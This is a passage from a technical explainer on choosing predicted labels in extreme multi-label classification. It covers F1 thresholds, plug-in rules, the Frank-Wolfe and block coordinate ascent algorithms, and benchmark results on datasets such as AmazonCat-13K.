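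The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so these results do not measure calibration. An agency could use such scores to choose which adverts to test further, but it would still need corrected estimates to decide what to pay for them.

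## Turning estimates into predicted labels

The agency can work out its threshold from its prices, but developers who tag encyclopedia articles usually have no prices. They instead choose a measure of quality, such as precision or F1, derive a prediction rule that would be optimal for the true probabilities η, and apply it to the estimates q. This is called a plug-in rule.

Plug-in rules differ in what they require of the probability estimates. Choosing the k most probable labels, which is the best rule for precision, requires only that the estimates rank each item's labels correctly. Rules that target rare labels require more than a correct ranking, and some require estimates whose errors are small even relative to very small probabilities.

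### The best threshold for F1

F1 measures how well a rule does on one label. Let π be the label's frequency, r the share of items for which the rule predicts the label, and t the share for which it predicts the label correctly. Then

F1 = 2t / (r + π)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, t/r, and recall, t/π. It does not count items where the rule correctly leaves the label out, so a rule that never predicts a rare label has an F1 of zero even though it is nearly always right.

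To find the best rule, let F* be the highest F1 that any rule can reach. Every rule then satisfies 2t ≤ F*(r + π), or

2t − F* r ≤ F* π

The best rule makes this an equality, so it maximizes 2t − F* r. Predicting the label for one more item adds η to the expected number of correct predictions and 1 to the number of predictions, which raises 2t − F* r if 2η exceeds F*. The best rule therefore predicts the label when η is above F*/2, half the best achievable F1.

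Suppose a tag applies with probability 0.6 to 1% of documents, with probability 0.25 to another 4%, and with probability 0.001 to the rest. Tagging only the first group gives an F1 of 0.445, tagging the first two gives 0.478, and tagging everything gives 0.033. The best threshold is half the highest F1, or 0.239. Documents with a probability of 0.25 are just above it and get the tag, although it is wrong for three in four of them.

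Since F1 never exceeds 1, the threshold never exceeds one half. Predicting a label of frequency π for every item gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), so the threshold is at least π/(1 + π). *Extreme F-Measure Maximization using Sparse Probability Estimates* (Jasinska, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2016) derives this range to narrow the search for good thresholds. For a label with the average frequency in Amazon-670K, the range is 0.000008 to 0.5.

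The threshold falls as a label gets harder to predict. If the items carry no information about a label, η equals π everywhere, which is just above the threshold of π/(1 + π), so the best rule predicts the label for every item. Maximising F1 therefore amounts to penalising false positives only lightly for the labels that a model predicts worst, which few users would do deliberately.

Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a tail label counts as much as a popular one. If a rule may predict any number of labels per item, each label's F1 depends only on that label's own predictions, and one can maximise macro-F1 by choosing a threshold for each label separately.

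### A population or a fixed set of items

The threshold F*/2 is best for the distribution that items come from. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent algorithms for multi-label classification with macro-at-k metrics*, call this goal population utility. One can also aim for the best result on a fixed set of items, which they call expected test utility.

The two goals can require different predictions. Suppose a test set consists of two documents, to which a tag applies with probabilities 0.9 and 0.42. Tagging only the first gives an expected F1 of 0.774, and tagging both gives 0.754. But in a population with equal numbers of such documents, tagging both kinds gives an F1 of 0.795, and tagging only the first kind gives 0.776. The results differ because F1 is a ratio, and its average over the possible outcomes differs from the ratio of the averages. The difference shrinks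 as the test set grows.

A rule for the population can label each item as it arrives, but a rule for a test set needs all the items first, so it suits a shop that rebuilds its recommendations at regular intervals.

### Tuning a threshold for every label

F* is unknown in practice, so a developer has to find the thresholds from data. Trying every threshold for every label would require an estimate for each label on each validation item, or ten billion estimates for 100,000 labels and 100,000 items. But F1 doesn't depend on items where the label is neither present nor predicted, so estimates below the lowest plausible threshold aren't needed.

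Jasinska and colleagues therefore use models that return only the larger estimates. Label trees can do this, and so can FastXML, an ensemble of decision trees whose leaves each hold only a few labels. They compared three ways of tuning the thresholds:

- Exhaustive search sorts a label's estimates and takes the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation items.
- Fixed candidates are a short list of values. In its simplest form, the method uses the same value for every label.
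- A running update goes through the items once and keeps adjusting the threshold to half of the F1 so far. If a label has 3 correct predictions among 7, and 5 items had the label, its F1 so far is 6/12 and its threshold is 0.25.

They trained each model on 80% of the training data and tuned the thresholds on the other 20%. The table gives macro-F1 on the test data, in percent.

| Dataset | Tree: search | Tree: fixed | Tree: running | FastXML: search | FastXML: fixed | FastXML: running |
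|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 | 21.16 | 20.41 | 21.56 | 19.58 | 17.04 | 18.93 |
| AmazonCat-13K | 31.64 | 34.83 | 33.13 | 37.28 | 41.07 | 42.46 |
| Wiki10-31K | 24.02 | 29.98 | 30.28 | 28.26 | 29.88 | 29.51 |
| Delicious-200K | 10.96 | 11.12 | 11.20 | 10.83 | 11.18 | 11.19 |
| WikiLSHTC-325K | 16.22 | 12.31 | 14.00 | 20.41 | 21.24 | 20.84 |
| Amazon-670K | 46.94 | 51.77 | 51.28 | 47.53 | 52.86 | 50.44 |

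Exhaustive search did worst in nine of the twelve comparisons, although it can find the best threshold on the validation items. Jasinska and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In Amazon-670K, a fifth of the training data contains only about 0.8 positives for an average label, so the threshold with the highest validation F1 depends largely on chance. The method was also slow at test time because it tended to choose low thresholds, which require searching more branches of the tree. On Delicious-200K, the tree computed about 29,000 scores per item with these thresholds and 216 with fixed ones.

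The high figures for Amazon-670K are probably due largely to the convention that a label's F1 is 1 if the label neither occurs in the test data nor is predicted. The test set has only 1.2 positives per label on average, so this can apply to many labels.

### What tuning can and cannot repair

Threshold tuning doesn't require calibrated estimates. An increasing distortion of a label's scores keeps the items in the same order, so some cut on the distorted scores selects the same items as the best cut on η. In the tagging example, a perfect model trained with asymmetric loss, without a margin, would output 0.53 where η is 0.239, so if the best cut on η were 0.239, tuning would place the cut on the outputs at 0.53. The distortion can differ between labels because each label has its own threshold.

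Calibration matters most for labels with too few positives to tune a threshold. These labels can share a threshold, but this works only if the same output means the same probability for different labels. Another option is to calculate F1 from the estimates alone, using the average estimate in place of π and the sum of the estimates for the predicted items in place of the number of correct predictions. This method needs no labelled data, but it assumes the estimates are calibrated.

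Suppose every estimate in the tagging example is half its true value, as happens when annotators miss half of the tags. The calculation then gives an F1 of 0.325 for tagging the first group and 0.274 for tagging the first two. The rule therefore leaves out the second group, which lowers the true F1 from 0.478 to 0.445. Tuning on enough correctly labelled documents would have kept both groups.

### Exactly k labels for each item

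When every item must receive exactly k labels, the labels compete for slots, and separate thresholds no longer work. The simplest case is a measure that adds up a fixed amount for each outcome. Let u_11 be the amount for a label that is present and predicted, u_10 for one that is present and left out, u_01 for one that is absent and predicted, and u_00 for one that is absent and left out. These amounts may differ between labels. Predicting label j, compared with leaving it out, changes the expected total by

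η_j (u_11 − u_10) + (1 − η_j)(u_01 − u_00) = a_j η_j + b_j

with a_j = u_11 − u_10 − u_01 + u_00 and b_j = u_01 − u_00. The best rule fills the slots with the k largest values of a_j η_j + b_j. The agency's expected earnings have this form too. Schultheis and colleagues give the numbers for several measures, where π_j is the frequency of label j:

| Measure | a_j | b_j | Order of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
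| Precision@k | 1 | 0 | η_j |
| Macro-recall | 1/π_j | 0 | η_j/π_j |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/(2π_j) + 1/(2(1 − π_j)) | −1/(2(1 − π_j)) | η_j/π_j − (1 − η_j)/(1 − π_j) |

Macro-recall is the share of a label's positives that a rule correctly predicts, averaged over labels. Balanced accuracy averages a label's recall with the share of its negatives that the rule leaves out. For rare labels, the rules that maximize these two measures are almost the same.

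Suppose one label has a probability of 0.30 on an item and a frequency of 0.1, and another has a probability of 0.02 and a frequency of 0.002. Dividing probability by frequency gives macro-recall scores of 3 and 10, so the second label is predicted ahead of the first even though it is probably wrong. This is because finding one positive of the rarer label raises its recall 50 times as much as finding one positive of the more common label raises that label's recall.

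The result depends heavily on the small estimate. If the model returns 0.005 instead of 0.02, the second label's score falls to 2.5 and the order reverses. This error is only 0.015, whereas the first label's estimate would have to rise from 0.30 to 1 to match the second label's original score. Log loss, unlike squared loss, penalises an error of this size far more near zero than near one half.

As with the agency's click values, applying the same increasing distortion to every label's probability can change which label is chosen. Suppose one label has η = 0.5 and a frequency of 0.05, and another has η = 0.04 and a frequency of 0.01. Dividing η by frequency gives scores of 10 and 4. A perfect model trained with asymmetric loss outputs 0.64 and 0.36 instead, which give scores of 12.8 and 36, so the wrong label comes first. Softmax outputs avoid this problem under macro-recall, because softmax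 divides all of an item's probabilities by the same number.

A lemma in the 2024 paper gives a matching guarantee. For macro-recall, the regret of the plug-in rule is at most the average over labels of

(mean of |η_j − q_j|) / π_j

so the estimates have to be accurate relative to each label's frequency. If the items determine a label completely and the model always returns its frequency, this ratio is almost 2. The guarantee is then empty, since recall cannot exceed 1. The rule also needs π_j itself, and a count of four positives determines a frequency only to within about 50%.

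### When predictions affect each other's value

Under macro-F1 and macro-precision, the value of a prediction depends on the predictions for other items. Suppose label A is expected to apply to 12 items in a test set, and a rule predicts it for 10 of them with 6 expected successes. Its F1 is about 12/22, or 0.545. One more prediction with η = 0.3 raises this to 0.548. Label B has 2 expected positives and no predictions yet, so a prediction with η = 0.1 raises its F1 from 0 to 0.067. Label B gets the slot because its gain is larger, but a second prediction with the same η would add less.

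The limit of k labels per item also makes the choices of labels depend on each other. Schultheis and colleagues (2024) give an example with three labels, two equally common items and two slots per item, in which the goal is to maximize the macro-average of Jaccard similarity, t/(r + π − t). Raising the probability of label 3 on item 2 from 0.4 to 0.8 changes the best labels for item 1 from labels 1 and 3 to labels 2 and 3. Label 3 now takes label 2's slot on item 2, so the rule has to predict label 2 on item 1 or not at all.

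Despite this, the best rule for the population has the same form as before. Schultheis and colleagues prove that it chooses the k largest values of a_j η_j + b_j for some fixed numbers a_j and b_j. They assume that the label probabilities have a continuous joint distribution and that the measure is smooth and improves whenever a rule corrects a mistake. For macro-F1, differentiating 2t/(r + π) gives the score

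(2η_j − F_j) / (r_j + π_j)

where F_j is the label's F1 under the best rule and r_j is how often that rule predicts it. Without a limit on the number of labels, one would predict every label with a positive score, which is the threshold F_j/2 again. The difficulty is that F_j and r_j depend on the rule that one is trying to find.

### The Frank-Wolfe method

Schultheis and colleagues solve this problem with an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for quadratic programming. It works as follows:

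1. Split the training data into two parts and train the label probability estimator on one of them.
2. Start with plain top-k prediction. On the other part of the data, count the correct and incorrect predictions for each label.
3. Compute a_j and b_j from these counts, using the slopes of the measure.
4. Form a new rule that picks the k largest values of a_j q_j + b_j, and count its correct and incorrect predictions.
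5. Find the probability α at which using the new rule, and otherwise the old one, gives the best value of the measure. Keep this mixture and return to step 3.

The algorithm stops when the best α is close to zero, usually after 3 to 10 rounds. It returns a list of rules with a probability for each. To label an item, the system draws one rule and applies it, so the same item can receive different labels at different times.

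Mixing the new rule with the old one limits overcorrection, as the first round for macro-F1 shows. A common label might have η = 0.5 on some item, a frequency of 0.1, an F1 of 0.6 and predictions for a tenth of the items, which gives it a score of 2. A label that top-k never predicts, with η = 0.02 and a frequency of 0.002, has a score of 20. The new rule therefore favours such labels and can easily predict them too often.

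With high probability, and up to constants, the regret of the final classifier is at most

mean Σ_j |η_j − q_j| + m² √(m log m log n / n) + m/(number of rounds)

for m labels and n training items. The first term is the estimation error, summed over labels. The second covers the error in counting on a finite sample, and the third covers stopping early. As n grows and the estimator improves, all three go to zero when the number of rounds grows in proportion to n.

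The bound is of little use for actual extreme classifiers. For AmazonCat-13K, its second term is over 200 million, ignoring constants, while macro-averaged measures never exceed 1. The proof also requires the measure to be concave in the counts. Macro-recall is linear, so it meets this condition, but macro-F1 and macro-precision are not concave, so for them the algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution.

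### Block coordinate ascent

For a fixed test set, Schultheis and colleagues proposed a different algorithm in 2023. Block coordinate ascent improves the predictions for one item at a time and needs no labels beyond those that trained the estimator:

1. Estimate the label probabilities for every test item, and start with k random labels for each.
2. For each label, keep three numbers: the number of predictions, the expected number of correct ones (the sum of the estimates for the predicted items), and the expected number of positives (the sum of all its estimates).
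3. Take one item and remove its predictions from these numbers. For every label, calculate how much the measure would rise if the item received that label.
4. Give the item the k labels with the largest gains, update the numbers, and move on to another item.
5. After a pass through all items, start another pass unless the last one brought almost no improvement.

No step can lower the calculated value of the measure, so the algorithm ends at a solution that no change to a single item's predictions can improve, though a better solution may exist. For macro-recall, the first pass finds the best predictions.

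Expected counts give the exact expected value of a measure that is linear in the true labels, such as macro-precision, but only an approximation for macro-F1. The approximation is worse for coverage, which depends only on whether each label has at least one correct prediction, so the algorithm uses an exact formula for it. The probability that label j has no correct prediction is the product of 1 − η_j(x) over the items that receive the label.

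The bound on the regret has two parts:

mB/√n + (2√m B/n) Σ_i √(Σ_j (η_j(x_i) − q_j(x_i))²)

Here n is the number of test items, and B measures how sensitive the metric is to changes in the counts. The first part of the bound comes from the approximation, and the second from the estimation error. For macro-F1, the sensitivity can be as high as 2/π_j. If all labels had the average frequency in Amazon-670K, the first part alone would be over 600 on its 153,025 test items. The bound does not cover macro-precision or coverage, because no finite B exists for them.

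In both bounds, the estimator's contribution is proportional to its error. Under the square-root bounds for strongly proper losses, that error can shrink as slowly as the square root of the excess training loss.

### Experiments with estimated probabilities

The 2024 experiments estimated label probabilities with neural networks on three small datasets and with a label tree on AmazonCat-13K. The table gives macro-F1, in percent, with three labels predicted per item. The rules use estimates from models trained with binary cross-entropy unless the table names another loss.

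| Rule | Mediamill (101 labels) | Flickr (195) | RCV1x (2,456) | AmazonCat-13K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 4.95 | 26.56 | 5.43 | 16.52 |
| Top 3, focal loss | 4.94 | 26.42 | 5.76 | not tested |
| Top 3, asymmetric loss | 4.80 | 26.12 | 6.46 | not tested |
| Estimate divided by √frequency | 10.54 | 24.21 | 13.09 | 45.70 |
| Estimate divided by frequency | 5.31 | 22.27 | 12.04 | 42.02 |
| Frank-Wolfe for macro-F1 | 12.21 | 29.43 | 12.09 | 40.90 |

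Changing the loss made little difference. The largest gain was about one point, from asymmetric loss on RCV1x, where changing the decision rule added more than six. This is expected because a perfect model trained with focal or asymmetric loss still ranks an item's labels by probability, so picking the top three still optimizes for precision.

On AmazonCat-13K, Frank-Wolfe raised macro-F1 from 16.5% with plain top-k to 40.9%, but dividing each estimate by the square root of the label's frequency gave 45.7%. The table reports Frank-Wolfe's best result from several ways of splitting the data, which slightly favours it. Schultheis and colleagues attribute the simple weighting's advantage to rare labels. Most labels in this dataset have fewer than ten positive training examples, too few to estimate η or the counts that determine a_j and b_j accurately. The simple weighting needs only each label's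 frequency. With ten labels per item, Frank-Wolfe did better, at 43.3% against 37.2%.

Aiming at macro-F1 also lowers precision. On AmazonCat-13K, 78.3% of the predicted labels were correct with plain top 3, 68.6% with Frank-Wolfe and 66.3% with the square-root weighting. Frank-Wolfe lost less precision than the square-root weighting, but its macro-F1 was also lower.

Block coordinate ascent did better than simple weighting in the 2023 experiments, which used estimates from the transformer LightXML. With three labels per item on AmazonCat-13K, macro-F1 was 13.8% for top-k, 39.3% for the square-root weighting and 47.9% for block coordinate ascent. Precision fell from 83.4% for top-k to 70.6% for block coordinate ascent.

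### Experiments with known probabilities

If poor estimates explain why simple weightings can win, their advantage should disappear when the estimates are exact. Wydmuch tested this by replacing the real labels of nine datasets with labels drawn at random from a model's own estimates, which makes those estimates exact by construction. Copying each dataset provided more items for counting and testing. Wydmuch then ran the same decision rules on the original data. The table gives macro-F1 with five labels per item, in percent.

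| Rule | AmazonCat-13K: exact | AmazonCat-13K: real | WikipediaLarge-500K: exact | WikipediaLarge-500K: real | Amazon-670K: exact | Amazon-670K: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 42.12 | 35.32 | 40.26 | 18.99 | 48.10 | 13.39 |
| Estimate divided by √frequency | 42.63 | 46.77 | 44.54 | 23.31 | 49.15 | 14.81 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 57.37 | 51.31 | 57.59 | 22.98 | 54.96 | 14.32 |
| Block coordinate ascent | 57.45 | 52.15 | 57.81 | 25.62 | 55.56 | 16.47 |

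With exact probabilities, both algorithms beat every simple weighting on all nine datasets and scored within 1.3 points of each other. This supports the explanation based on poor estimates. The drop from the exact to the real columns does not measure the effect of those estimates alone, because the drawn labels also differ from the real ones.

On the real data, the square-root weighting beat Frank-Wolfe on three of the nine datasets, including the two with the most labels. Block coordinate ascent had the highest macro-F1 on every dataset except Wiki10-31K, where it reached 8.1% and dividing by the label frequency, the rule for macro-recall, reached 9.0%.

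Wydmuch attributes the weakness of Frank-Wolfe to overfitting. The method needs labelled data for its counts, but holding out some of each rare label's few positives would make the estimator worse. Wydmuch therefore used the same training data to fit the estimator and to compute the counts, as in some of the 2024 runs. An estimator performs better on its training items than on new ones, so the counts are too favourable.

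Macro-precision suffers most from overfitting, because a label predicted only once, and correctly, has a precision of 100%. On AmazonCat-13K, macro-precision was 58.9% with Frank-Wolfe and 71.4% with block coordinate ascent. To reduce the overfitting, Wydmuch added a small constant to the denominator of each measure and tuned it for Frank-Wolfe on held-out data. This may partly explain why Frank-Wolfe beat the square-root weighting on AmazonCat-13K here, after losing to it in 2024 with both three and five labels per item.

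Block coordinate ascent avoids using the labels a second time, but it also has an advantage in these comparisons because it has access to the whole test set before it predicts anything, which isn't possible in some applications. The benchmarks' training and test sets are also not random samples of the same population, which affects Frank-Wolfe more because it fits its rule on the training set and applies it to the test set.

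Optimising some measures alone gives poor results. In the 2023 experiments, maximising coverage on AmazonCat-13K with three labels per item raised it from 33.1% to 82.7%, but only 4.3% of the predicted labels were correct. Both algorithms can instead maximise a weighted average of precision and a macro-averaged measure. Wydmuch found that a small weight on the macro-averaged measure greatly improved results for rare labels with little loss of precision, and that larger weights reduced precision progressively more. Trying a new weight only requires rerunning the decision rule on the existing estimates, so a developer can train the model before deciding how much precision to give up.
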